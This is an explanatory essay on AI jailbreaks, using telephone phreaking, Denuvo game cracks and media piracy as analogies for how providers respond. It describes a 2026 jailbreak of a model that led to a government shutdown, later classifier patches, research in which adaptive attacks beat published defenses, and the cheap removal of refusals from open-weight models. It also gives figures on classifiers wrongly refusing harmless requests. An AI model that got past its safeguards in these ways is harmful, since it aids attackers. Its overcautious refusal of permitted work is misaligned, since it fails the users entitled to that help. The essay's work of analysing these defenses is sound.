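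The shutdown lasted 19 days for the public. On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff began negotiating at the Commerce Department the next day. The government let some US organizations use Mythos again on June 26. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, or filter, to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked that technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When a request was blocked, Fable passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding more restricted and couldn't get answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to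 new models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks.

### When the provider pays for a jailbreak

A jailbreak may cost an AI provider nothing, so the provider has less reason to stop it than AT&T had to stop blue boxes. A government can make jailbreaks costly to the provider through fines, lawsuits or the suspension of a model, which gives the provider a stronger reason to test its safeguards before a release and to fix weaknesses quickly.

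How well this works depends on what triggers the penalty. If any jailbreak can lead to a shutdown, and no provider can prevent them all, even a careful provider is at risk. It can lower that risk by blocking more harmless requests, as Anthropic did, or by offering its best models to fewer people, but both measures also harm honest customers. Some of these customers were defending computer systems when they lost Fable, and CEPA, a policy institute, argued that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt defenders.

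Severe penalties could also make providers less willing to let outsiders look for weaknesses, since researchers given early access might produce the report that gets the product shut down. Competitors would have a reason to produce such reports. Amazon was unlikely to sabotage Anthropic, since it is a major investor in the company and supplies it with computing power, but another company might have less to lose.

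A fairer rule would follow the FCC's decisions on telephone fraud, which considered whether a company had tried to prevent the fraud. For AI, regulators would consider what precautions the provider had taken, how much harm the jailbreak made possible and how quickly the provider responded once it knew about the jailbreak.

Regulators would also need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily someone could learn the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three factors.

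This would have helped in June, when the two sides had no common measure of how serious Amazon's finding was. But the existing tools in the first question include other companies' models, so the same jailbreak scores lower as those models improve. If several companies released equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them could count as minor, because an attacker could get the same help from the others.

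## Closing the technical hole

The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report recognizes one technique. It fixed that jailbreak but didn't change whatever lets people talk a model past its safeguards, so they can keep looking for others. A provider that patches bypasses one at a time should expect to keep patching until it removes the condition they all depend on. Removing that condition usually means rebuilding part of the system, and sometimes the condition is something customers need.

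AT&T did eventually rebuild its system, and the blue box stopped working.

### Voices and controls on the same line

Long-distance calls traveled over trunks, the lines between switches. While a trunk was idle, the switches at both ends sent a steady 2,600-hertz tone along it. The tone stopped when a call took over the trunk and started again when the caller hung up.

When a phreak played the tone during a toll-free call, the distant switch reacted as if he had hung up. When the tone stopped, the switch treated the trunk as starting a new call and waited for a number. Each digit was a pair of tones from a set of six. That allowed 15 pairs, enough for ten digits and a few commands, such as those marking the start and end of a number.

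The distant switch could check that a tone had the right pitch, but not who had sent it. AT&T had accepted this weakness because any line that could carry a voice could also carry the tones, so the company didn't have to build a second network for its signals. Its engineers considered a separate channel in the 1950s and rejected it as too expensive and difficult.

AT&T began to introduce common channel interoffice signaling, or CCIS, in 1976, 15 years after the Bell System found its first blue box. Switches exchanged digital messages over a separate data link, and a single link could handle the signals for thousands of trunks. A caller could still play tones, but they traveled only on the voice line, which the switches no longer monitored for commands. CCIS therefore also defeated any new box that imitated the tones in a way AT&T hadn't anticipated.

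### Why the change took so long

Technology was one obstacle to closing the hole. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978), a paper from AT&T's Bell Labs, explains that only recent advances had made the system practical on a large scale. It also mentions the need for faster signaling and far more capacity. AT&T thus had reasons unrelated to fraud for replacing the tones, so it is hard to say how much it paid to get rid of the blue box.

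Fraud alone might not have justified the expense of new signaling for the whole country. Gum and Oxford put the provable losses from electronic devices at $1 million a year, but warned that the real total could be many times higher. The internal memo that Rosenbaum mentioned put the losses from phreaking at $50 million a year. Over ten years, a perfect fix would have saved $10 million by the first figure and $500 million by the second. The expense would have been far too high if the lower figure was right, though perhaps reasonable if the higher one was.

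Converting only some of the trunks also gave limited protection, because a phreak needed just one old trunk that he could reach with a free call. In *What May be the End of Blue Boxing*, a phreak writing as The Kook called blue boxes "a dwindling resource" but told readers not to throw theirs away, because the old trunks were still by far the most common. Most of the conversion happened over the following decade. An exchange in Wawina, Minnesota, one of the last in the US to use the old tones, kept them until June 2006.

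### Catching blue boxes in the meantime

Until the new signaling arrived, phone companies had to find blue boxes one at a time. The testimony that Full Disclosure reprinted describes how the local company did this in Las Vegas in 1973. It searched computer printouts of toll-free calls for any that made no sense, such as a half-hour call to an airline's information office. It then attached a device to the suspect's line that recorded the signals on paper tape. Once the FBI had a search warrant, agents waited near the suspect's home. When the company reported that somebody was using a blue box, the agents got word by radio to go in.

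Between April and October the company gave the FBI about 32 telephone numbers. Five cases led to prosecutions, and the US Attorney declined seven more. Some searches found no box. The agent in charge, who had spent ten years in Chicago, thought the method would be almost impossible to use in a city of apartment towers, where agents couldn't reach the right door within a few minutes.

AT&T's lawyer told the commission that the company had been involved in about a thousand cases over the previous decade. Gum and Oxford report 160 arrests and 144 convictions in 1976, a conviction rate of 90 percent. But if tens of thousands of Americans were dabbling in phreaking, as newspapers suggested, fewer than 2 percent of them were arrested that year.

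The well-known phreak who offered free lessons in AT&T's magazine thought the company was wasting money on security staff. He claimed it already had equipment that could cut off calls from 95 to 98 percent of blue boxes, for much less than it spent on investigators, and that only people who really hated the company would carry on. He didn't know AT&T's costs, and he had been to prison, so he had his own reasons to prefer this approach. But the company could by then detect some fraudulent calls in progress, so disconnecting them seems at least feasible. The control tones would still have shared a line with callers' voices, with a machine monitoring for misuse.

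Full Disclosure argued in 1991 that the legal problem "became moot" once the industry had closed the hole, and predicted that laws against computer hacking would fail for the same reason laws against blue boxes had. It was mostly right about the blue box. CCIS disabled boxes that raids could not have reached because nobody had identified their owners, but people still wanted free calls.

### Where the phreaks went next

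Many phreaks turned to stolen calling codes and office switchboards. A blue box imitated the telephone company's own equipment, but a caller with a stolen code imitated a customer, so CCIS carried his call like any other.

Other phreaks found places where the old weakness remained. Pay phones used tones on the voice line to report how many coins a caller had put in, and a pocket device called a red box imitated those tones. Red boxes still worked on many American pay phones in the 1990s. Some countries kept the older signaling for years after AT&T began to replace it, so phreaks dialed toll-free numbers that connected to those countries and then took control of the lines.

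Phreaks who cared more about exploring than about free calls had computers to explore instead. But bulletin boards gave them a new reason to make long calls, so home computing may have increased demand for stolen codes even as it reduced interest in the telephone network itself.

### Denuvo and the value of a delay

A publisher who sells a game for people to run on their own computers can't copy AT&T's solution. The customer has the game, its copy protection and the machine that runs them. With enough skill and patience, he can watch every step the program takes and change any of them. A publisher can avoid this by keeping an essential part of the game on its own servers, as many online games do, but then the game stops working whenever the servers do.

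Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells publishers less ambitious protection, software that makes a game slow and difficult to crack. Publishers pay for as long as the protection is active, and many quietly remove it after a couple of months of sales, according to *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026).

The best estimate of this delay's value comes from William Volckmann's study of 86 games protected by Denuvo. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20 percent of its total revenue, while one after six weeks cost about 5 percent. After 12 weeks a crack made practically no difference, because most games had already earned nearly all their revenue.

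If R is what a game would earn without a crack, and L is the share it loses when the crack appears in a given week, then holding off a first-week crack until week t is worth:

R × (L in week 1 − L in week t)

For an imaginary game that would earn $50 million, Volckmann's estimates give these amounts:

| First crack appears | Share of revenue lost | Revenue lost | Value of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
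| In the first week | about 20% | $10 million | None |
| After six weeks | about 5% | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| After 12 weeks | practically none | practically none | about $10 million |

Three quarters of the benefit comes from the first six weeks. Copy protection that is certain to be cracked can still be worth buying if it costs less than the sales it protects and doesn't drive away too many customers. Some players blame Denuvo for slowing their games down, which gives publishers another reason to remove it early.

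The estimates are rougher than they look in the table. Volckmann had no sales figures and instead used player counts and user reviews on Steam, the largest PC games store. Crackers may also target the most anticipated games first, and those games might lose sales at a different rate. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that the timing of cracks was unrelated to a game's price or ratings, which makes this less of a worry. The article gives an average loss of 15 percent over the first 12 weeks and a median of 20 percent.

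### Denuvo in 2026

At the end of 2025, pirates developed a bypass that worked on many games at once. It ran beneath Windows, intercepted Denuvo's security checks and gave the answers a legitimate copy would give. By April 2026, reports cited in HotHardware's *DRM war escalates as hackers crack Denuvo* suggested that people could crack or bypass every Denuvo-protected single-player game except virtual reality titles. TechSpot reported that pirates had defeated the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within a few hours.

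On Volckmann's figures, a publisher in that position would lose about 20 percent of its revenue. The real loss was probably smaller, because his figures come from ordinary cracks, and the new bypass made people turn off some of Windows's security features. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) notes that some players refused to give a hacker's software such deep access to their computers and waited for a conventional crack. A cracker known as voices38 supplied many of these. The first conventional crack of a game released in 2026 took just over a month, according to Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's anti-piracy era coming to an end*, so Denuvo still delayed cautious pirates.

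Irdeto said it was working on a technical countermeasure, and in September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 over 26 games. Two weeks later, the group behind the general bypass reportedly shut down, and a member cited the risk of legal action (TweakTown, *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*, 2026). The suit had less effect on voices38. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that court-approved requests to Discord, Reddit and Steam's owner, Valve, failed to reveal who voices38 was. The cracker had deleted one Steam account the day the court approved the requests, and went on releasing cracks.

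### Where AI safeguards fit

A language model has the same weakness as the old telephone network. It receives the provider's instructions, the user's request and any attached documents as one sequence of text. Providers train their models to give the provider's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the system physically prevents a user's text from having the same effect as an instruction from the provider.

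A separate channel for the provider's instructions would help, especially against commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document, but it would not stop jailbreaks the way CCIS stopped blue boxes. Callers had no legitimate reason to send control tones to a distant switch, so AT&T could remove that ability without other callers noticing. People use a language model by telling it what to do in ordinary language, and a dangerous request can look much like a harmless one. Even a model that always distinguished the user's instructions from the provider's would still have to work out what the user was asking for.

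Unlike Denuvo, though, the provider of a closed model can see every request and change the system for everyone at once.

| System | Who runs it | What the provider can fix after release | Whether the provider can see attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s telephone network | AT&T | Everything, over many years | Some, with special equipment |
| Game protected by Denuvo | The player | Later games and updates, but no copy already cracked | Rarely |
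| Closed AI model | The provider | Filters within days, and the model itself more slowly | Yes, though it may not recognize them |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | Later versions only | No |

Fast fixes also mean that someone selling jailbreaks needs more subscribers to break even. But a provider can only fix a problem it has noticed, and some of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested still worked after more than 240 days online.

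A patch may also stop fewer attacks than it appears to. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and hidden commands. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time. However, the researchers could keep trying, while a provider might notice a customer doing that and close the account.

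### How much harder classifiers have made it

Classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs resemble the detection equipment AT&T used before CCIS. They leave the shared channel in place, but they can block a request immediately, without waiting for a search warrant or a radio car. Researchers usually test these systems by looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden question. Like the general bypass for Denuvo, a universal jailbreak saves people from starting again each time.

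Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test. The company invited outsiders to try to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, mostly about weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a single jailbreak that got full answers to all ten. That version was impractical, though, because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

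Anthropic then built a more usable version and tried it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. 86 percent of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased computing costs by 24 percent. In February 2025 the company opened this version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight levels of questions. Four passed every level, one using a universal jailbreak.

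Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), wrongly refused far fewer requests, about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and added very little to computing costs. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but they found one serious weakness.

Even small refusal rates affect many people for each dangerous request blocked, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that ten requests in every million are dangerous and that the classifier catches all of them. At a refusal rate of 0.38 percent, it would also block about 3,800 harmless requests, or 380 for each dangerous one. At 0.05 percent, it would block about 500, or 50 for each dangerous one. The figure of ten is invented, but with any realistic figure, the great majority of blocked requests would be harmless.

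Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, so outside measurements are valuable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two models released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the later one. The institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

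By June 2026 the best safeguards had lasted much longer. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, the UK institute, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. In its statement on the government's order, Anthropic said that none of them had yet found a universal jailbreak. It also acknowledged complaints from many users that the safeguards blocked too much.

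These figures don't form a single trend, because the testers had different skills and attacked different models. A thousand hours from a crowd of beginners may achieve less than ten from an expert. Amazon's researchers also got forbidden help from Fable 5 without a universal jailbreak. Still, tests by both Anthropic and the UK government showed that broad jailbreaks had become much harder to find, at least for the dangers that providers guard most heavily. The figures are weak evidence about sexual content or other subjects that providers put less effort into filtering.

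Volckmann found that delaying a game's crack by 12 weeks captures nearly all the benefit of copy protection, but this result doesn't carry over directly to AI. A crack does a publisher little harm once the game has made most of its money, whereas advice on making a biological weapon would be as dangerous after 12 weeks as before. A delay may be more useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to find and fix the software flaws that a new model would help attackers exploit.

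### Why nobody can patch a downloaded model

None of this protects an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A classifier is usually a separate program, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. The developer can train a safer version after discovering a jailbreak, but nobody has to install it.

Users can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. *BadLlama* (Gade and colleagues, 2023) found that doing this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200, with little loss of ability. Someone who has done it doesn't need to look for jailbreaks, and can share the altered model with people who lack the skill. Such sharing explains the thousands of models labeled "uncensored" that ThreatDown counted on Hugging Face.

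Denuvo can at least improve the copy protection on its next customer's game, and pirates then have to start again. A better-protected open model doesn't force jailbreakers to start again unless it is also more capable than the old one, because they can keep using the model they have.

The developer's best chance to close the hole is therefore before release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about biological threats from the training data of fairly small models would keep them from learning dangerous material. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

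This comes closer to what AT&T did than any filter does, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method would protect less against a user who already had the right documents. It would also be hard to apply to cyberattacks. A model learns to find flaws in software from much the same material that teaches it to write good code, so removing that material would leave an assistant that few people would want.

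## Making the lawful route cheaper and easier

A company can also compete with circumvention by selling people what they want on terms they will accept. In 2003 James Gianopulos, co-chairman of the film studio Twentieth Century Fox, said, "We can't compete with free." Steve Jobs, whose iTunes store had just begun to sell music downloads, argued the same year that nobody would ever stop piracy and that companies had to compete with it.

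Lawful products have repeatedly drawn some customers away from piracy, but most of the piracy has continued. This evidence supports Jobs's view better than the stronger version many people now hold, that piracy ends once the lawful product is good enough.

### Cheaper calls after the Bell System's breakup

In January 1984 an antitrust settlement split the Bell System's local telephone companies from AT&T, which kept the long-distance business but had to compete harder for it. AT&T's average revenue per minute of interstate calling fell from 32 cents in 1984 to 18 cents by the mid-1990s, according to the FCC's *Trends in Telephone Service* (1996). The average for all companies was 8 cents by 2001 (FCC, 2003).

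A blue box cost about $300 in the late 1970s. If one had still worked, its owner would have needed to make more and more calls to recover that price:

| Date | Average price of an interstate minute | Calls needed to recover $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 32 cents | 16 hours |
| Mid-1990s | 18 cents | 28 hours |
| 2001 | 8 cents | 63 hours |

Cheaper calls gave people less reason to buy a blue box, but they came too late to explain much of its decline. AT&T had begun moving its control signals off the voice lines in 1976, and the phreaks' newsletter TAP closed the same year the Bell System broke up. As prices fell during the 1980s, telephone companies also replaced most of their older switches with computerized ones and, late in the decade, began converting to a newer signaling system. To separate the effects of lower prices from those of network changes, a researcher would need data from a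 region that got the new prices but kept the old network, and the national figures don't isolate one.

Phone fraud as a whole did not decline as calls got cheaper. Industry and Secret Service estimates from the early 1990s put it at $1 billion a year or more, after nearly a decade of falling prices. But much of the street trade was in international calls, which were still expensive. They averaged 52 cents a minute in 2000, about six times the interstate rate, and 35 cents in 2001. By then the FCC listed sellers of prepaid calling cards as a separate type of long-distance company, and an immigrant who wanted to phone home could lawfully buy in a shop what the hustlers had sold. So price probably explains which calls people stole better than it explains why they gave up blue boxes.

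### What happened when NBC left iTunes

Television provides better evidence, because networks have sometimes added or removed their shows while their competitors changed nothing. In 2007 NBC, which reportedly supplied 40 percent of the video on iTunes, quarreled with Apple over prices. Apple removed NBC's older shows on December 1. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) measured the effect on piracy by counting downloads through Mininova, then the most popular website for finding pirated files on BitTorrent.

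Piracy might have risen that month anyway, so the researchers used ABC, CBS and Fox, whose shows remained on iTunes, as a comparison group, and calculated:

effect = (change in NBC piracy) − (change in piracy of the other networks)

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the removal, as they had in the two weeks before it. In the two weeks after it, piracy of the other networks' shows rose by 5.8 percent, and piracy of NBC's rose by a further 11.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 19.4 percent). There was no such gap in the same weeks of 2008, when no network left.

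Danaher and colleagues put the increase in pirated downloads at about 48,000 a day, though multiplying their own averages gives closer to 45,000. Either figure is about twice the 23,000 episodes a day that NBC had been selling on iTunes. The researchers' explanation is that people first have to learn how BitTorrent works and get over any qualms about using it, but after that, each extra episode is free and easy to get. Some former customers may therefore have pirated far more than they had bought. However, the confidence interval is wide enough that the true increase could have been smaller than NBC's lost sales.

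If the hard part of piracy is getting started, some people who have started will keep pirating even when a lawful route is available. When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its shows fell by 7.7 percent relative to other networks' shows, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The new television season began at the same time and made the figures noisy, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

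### ABC joins Hulu

ABC made the opposite change on July 6, 2009, when it began putting shows on Hulu, a free streaming site funded by advertisements. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*, compared nine ABC series that joined the site with 62 series whose availability stayed the same. They looked only at the five latest episodes of each series, because Hulu offered no others.

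Average daily downloads of the ABC episodes fell by 41 percent over the following four weeks, while those of the comparison group fell by 23 percent. Both were expected to fall in summer, as interest in the past season faded. After adjustment for differences between episodes, the fall was 18 percent larger for the ABC shows. Because the ABC group had only nine series, a gap that size could fairly easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.13), though the evidence was somewhat stronger over shorter periods.

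MESA's *Streaming Sharing Stealing* (2016), a set of slides from an entertainment industry conference, reports a third case, in which piracy of a studio's older films fell by 6.5 percent after the studio released them on iTunes in 2012. In all three cases, there was less piracy when a lawful source was available, and the NBC case shows that even a paid store can compete with free copies. But in the case with the largest effect, more than four fifths of the piracy remained.

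### The French law and the shop that was already open

iTunes had been selling music in France since 2004, so French listeners who were still pirating in 2009 already had a lawful alternative. That year France passed its law against repeated file sharing, known as HADOPI after the agency that enforced it. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, used weekly iTunes sales from the four largest record companies to see whether the law sent more people to the store.

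The researchers compared France with the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, the five other European countries with the highest iTunes sales. The store had opened in all six countries within five months of each other, and French sales had followed the same trend as sales in the other five until March 2009, when Google searches for "HADOPI" first surged. The researchers credited the law with raising French song sales by more than a fifth, or about 90,000 extra songs a week.

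The increase in sales was 30 percent for rap and hip-hop, which French listeners pirated most, 17 percent for rock and pop, and 7 percent for a group that included classical music and jazz. This pattern would be expected if pirates were becoming customers, but the estimates for each genre were too imprecise to prove that the increases differed. The study also measured sales, not piracy. The music industry's trade body paid one of the researchers to present the results and write a non-technical version, though the team did the research independently.

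Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, instead credit the rise in iTunes sales to publicity about lawful services. They base this on a survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. On average, respondents put the chance of getting caught at 36 percent, but those who thought it higher were no less likely to share files once the researchers allowed for the effect of people's own experience on their estimates. Some people who knew many other pirates seem to have moved to download sites that the agency didn't monitor.

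That explanation doesn't fit the dates well, because sales rose in spring 2009 and the agency's own campaigns began only in mid-2010. The survey is also limited because everyone in it lived under the law. It could compare people who feared the law more or less, but it couldn't show how they would have behaved without it. A scare that moved many people to iTunes in 2009 might barely show up in their answers three years later.

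On either account, having a lawful store was not enough, because some people used it only after piracy began to look riskier or after they heard more about the alternatives. *Why Digital Media Require a Strategic Rethink*, by two of the researchers, Smith and Telang, advises companies to make lawful content easier to get and pirated content riskier, "and consumers will behave". The advice fits their results, but those results fall well short of showing that consumers will behave.

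### Piracy since streaming split up

Hulu appealed to viewers in 2009 because it put shows from several competing networks in one place. Ten years later the owners of those networks were starting their own services, including Disney+ in 2019 and NBC's Peacock in 2020, and a viewer who wanted everything had to pay for several subscriptions. The NBC result suggests that this fragmentation should have increased piracy.

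Piracy did rise, at least for a time. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy websites and sells its data to the entertainment industry, counted about 130 billion visits to them in 2020 and 229 billion in 2023. Its total for 2024, published in 2025, fell to 216 billion, still two thirds higher than in 2020.

Streaming can't be responsible for all of this. Nearly a third of the visits in 2024 were to sites for pirated publications, mostly Japanese comics, and television accounted for less than half. The total also fell in 2024, although viewers still needed just as many subscriptions. And unlike the NBC study, MUSO's count has no comparison group. The count does show that a good lawful service won't keep piracy down permanently if the companies behind it later make it more expensive or less convenient.

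### Four kinds of demand for AI

People who pirated an NBC comedy wanted the same thing as people who bought it, but people who get around an AI provider's barriers want several different things, so a lawful offer that suits some of them is useless to others.

| What the person wants | Lawful offer that could meet it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A lower price | Cheaper plans | Thieves can always charge less |
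| Service in a blocked country | Regional sales | Governments and providers have reasons for the block |
| Lawful content that the model refuses | Adult modes, fewer wrong refusals, vetted access for professionals | Some of these need proof of age, identity or purpose |
| Help with serious harm | None | No provider should offer it |

People who jailbreak for fun don't fit any row of the table. They want to beat the safeguard, so a model that answered them freely would take away the challenge.

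### Lower prices and blocked countries

Providers have already cut some prices. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees a month (less than $5), compared with about $20 for its standard plan. It extended the cheaper plan to other countries in January 2026. The plan helps a student who wants a chatbot more than it helps programmers who pay by the token and can run up large bills in a day.

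A provider can't match resellers' discounts of 70 to 90 percent or more, because it has to pay for the computing power behind every answer, while an extra download costs a film studio almost nothing. But the iTunes case suggests that it doesn't have to match them. Customers bought episodes they could have had for free, because buying was easier and felt safer. Resold AI access also has hidden drawbacks, since the customer may get the wrong model and a stranger can read every prompt. A moderate price cut might therefore win back people who care about getting the right model or keeping their prompts private.

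Cheap plans can also supply the resellers, who already exploit the free credits and discounts that Qian describes. A provider that offers a low price to students or to one poor country therefore has to keep other people from buying at that price and reselling elsewhere.

Many buyers can't buy from the provider at all, so its price hardly matters to them. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's API is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran, and they found that most researchers whose papers used resellers worked in places such as China. iTunes gave customers a convenient lawful option, but these customers find it more convenient to use an unauthorized seller.

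Selling in those countries would satisfy most of these buyers, and research on films suggests that even short delays matter. Every ten days between a DVD's domestic and foreign releases reduced foreign sales by 2 to 3 percent, according to MESA. But studios delayed DVDs for commercial reasons, and American AI companies exclude China partly to keep their models from Chinese competitors and China's military. Selling there would serve those groups as well as the students. An American company would also need Beijing's permission, since Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment.

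If the fixed-cost theory is right, a block may also be hard to undo. Once a programmer has found a reseller and changed the address in his software, he can keep using it with no further effort. Other people may copy the address along with his code. GitHub projects that used the resellers in the audit had more than 58,000 stars by December 2025, so the code has many potential users. A provider that opened its service in China would have to win these people back, much as NBC had to in 2008.

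### Lawful requests that models refuse

Much jailbreaking seems to have been aimed at getting content that is legal for adults, such as the sexually explicit role-play that Piet and colleagues often found among the early prompts. If a provider's own service offered this content to adults, many of the people seeking it would have little reason to look for a jailbreak.

Companies have had trouble introducing adult modes. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults that December, but the company postponed the feature and had not released it by the end of March 2026. xAI had been offering sexual content through Grok since the summer of 2025. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualized pictures of real women and children. Written fiction about invented adults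 doesn't carry that danger, so a provider could allow it while still refusing to alter photographs.

An adult mode also has to check ages, and some customers won't want their names attached to their requests. They can already download an uncensored open model and use it with more privacy than any age-checked service can offer.

Providers can reduce wrong refusals without asking anyone for identification, as Anthropic did when it improved its classifiers. OpenAI took another approach with GPT-5 in August 2025, training the model to give as much of an answer as it safely could instead of either helping fully or refusing. A person who asks how a poison works might get the biology without a recipe. This helps most with questions where only some details are dangerous.

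### Vetted access in 2026

Professionals sometimes need those details. A security engineer may have to write code that exploits a flaw to prove the flaw is real, and a vaccine researcher may need to discuss how a virus infects cells. The same requests from a stranger could be preparation for an attack, and the text alone may not show whether they are.

Vetted access gives the provider more information about the user. An applicant proves who he is and explains his work, and the provider relaxes some filters for his account while continuing to monitor it. By 2026 such programs were well established in security. In February OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let customers who verified their identity do more defensive work without being refused. In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to about 50 organizations and withheld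 it from the public. The company restricted access to Mythos 5 in a similar way in June.

Access for biologists was less developed. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could exempt vetted customers from some of its biological filters, but when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, users still complained that it refused basic biology questions. Mistakes in biology could kill far more people, so providers have reason to move slowly.

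These programs favor people who work for recognized institutions. A hospital's security team can show a contract and a company address, but a self-taught 19-year-old who finds flaws in his spare time has little to show, and he is the kind of person who might otherwise turn to jailbreaks. Approved users can also lose access suddenly, as defenders did when the government's order took Mythos 5 offline in June 2026.

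A vetted account is also worth more to a thief. Any stolen key gives the thief free use of a model, but a vetted customer's key would also give access to a model that refuses less. The provider therefore has to keep checking who is using the account after approving its owner.

### Whether wider access leaves fewer people to watch

The main objection to all these offers is that they also help dangerous people. Some applicants will lie, criminals can buy a cheap plan too, and a model that refuses less will sometimes answer a question it should have refused.

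Supporters reply that lawful offers draw harmless people away from resellers and jailbreaks, so that those who remain are fewer and more suspicious. Resellers would also lose much of the income that keeps them in business. The strength of this reply depends on how many harmless people switch. Suppose that 10,000 people get around a provider's barriers, that ten of them are dangerous, and that none of the ten accepts the lawful offer:

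| Harmless people who switch | People left to watch | Dangerous people among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 18 percent | about 8,200 | 1 in 820 |
| 90 percent | about 1,010 | 1 in 101 |

If lawful AI services drew away only the same share of people as Hulu did, investigators would hardly notice the difference. The share could be higher, because Hulu added only a few episodes of each show, while an adult mode or a regional service could meet nearly all of a customer's needs. Even if lawful services drew away 90 percent, a hundred harmless people would remain for every dangerous one, so joining the remaining group would still be poor evidence that someone meant harm.

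The reply also depends on vetting to keep dangerous people out. If two of the ten got through, the provider would know more about them than before, but they would have a model with fewer safeguards. That could be a bad trade in biology, where one success might be catastrophic. The objection has almost no force for written erotica, since a dangerous person gains nothing from it, and many people might stop jailbreaking.

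## Paying and hiring the people who find bypasses

Cheaper or less restricted services appeal to people who want what a bypass gets them. The people who find bypasses often care more about the challenge, so a provider that wants their help has to offer something else. Companies first hired a few of them, and later added cash rewards, contests and promises not to sue.

### From phreaking to paid work

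Some phone phreaks found jobs because of their notoriety. Joe Engressia, the blind whistler, later worked for a telephone company. Apple hired John Draper in 1977 to design a telephone accessory for the Apple II. He was arrested for the third time that same year, so the job evidently didn't keep him out of trouble. He later wrote EasyWriter, a word processor that IBM offered for its first personal computer in 1981.

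Software pirates had a harder time using their skills openly because their best work was evidence against them. Members of the related demoscene, who were not necessarily better programmers, could show employers what they had made. In the 1990s, members of two demo groups, The Silents in Sweden and Future Crew in Finland, helped found the game studios DICE and Remedy.

An employer can hire only people it knows about, but with a bug bounty it can offer to pay any outsider who privately reports a weakness. Netscape started one of the first bug bounties in 1995, for flaws in its web browser.

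### The iPhone hobby and copyright law

AI jailbreaks take their name from the iPhone, where jailbreaking means removing Apple's limits on what software the phone can run. Hobbyists managed it within weeks of the first iPhone's release in June 2007. Apple didn't open its App Store until July 2008, and the original phone had no games, according to Cult of Mac. Jay Freeman, known as Saurik, built Cydia, an unofficial store for software that Apple didn't allow. *La renaissance du jailbreak* (Bada, 2026) describes jailbreaking in those years as almost a rite of passage for enthusiasts. JailbreakMe, a free tool by a teenager named Nicholas Allegra, let owners jailbreak their phones just by visiting a web page.

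The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and Apple argued that the ban covered jailbreaking an iPhone. But the Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions, and in July 2010 exempted people who jailbreak phones to run lawfully obtained software. Later rulings renewed the exemption and in 2015 extended it to tablets.

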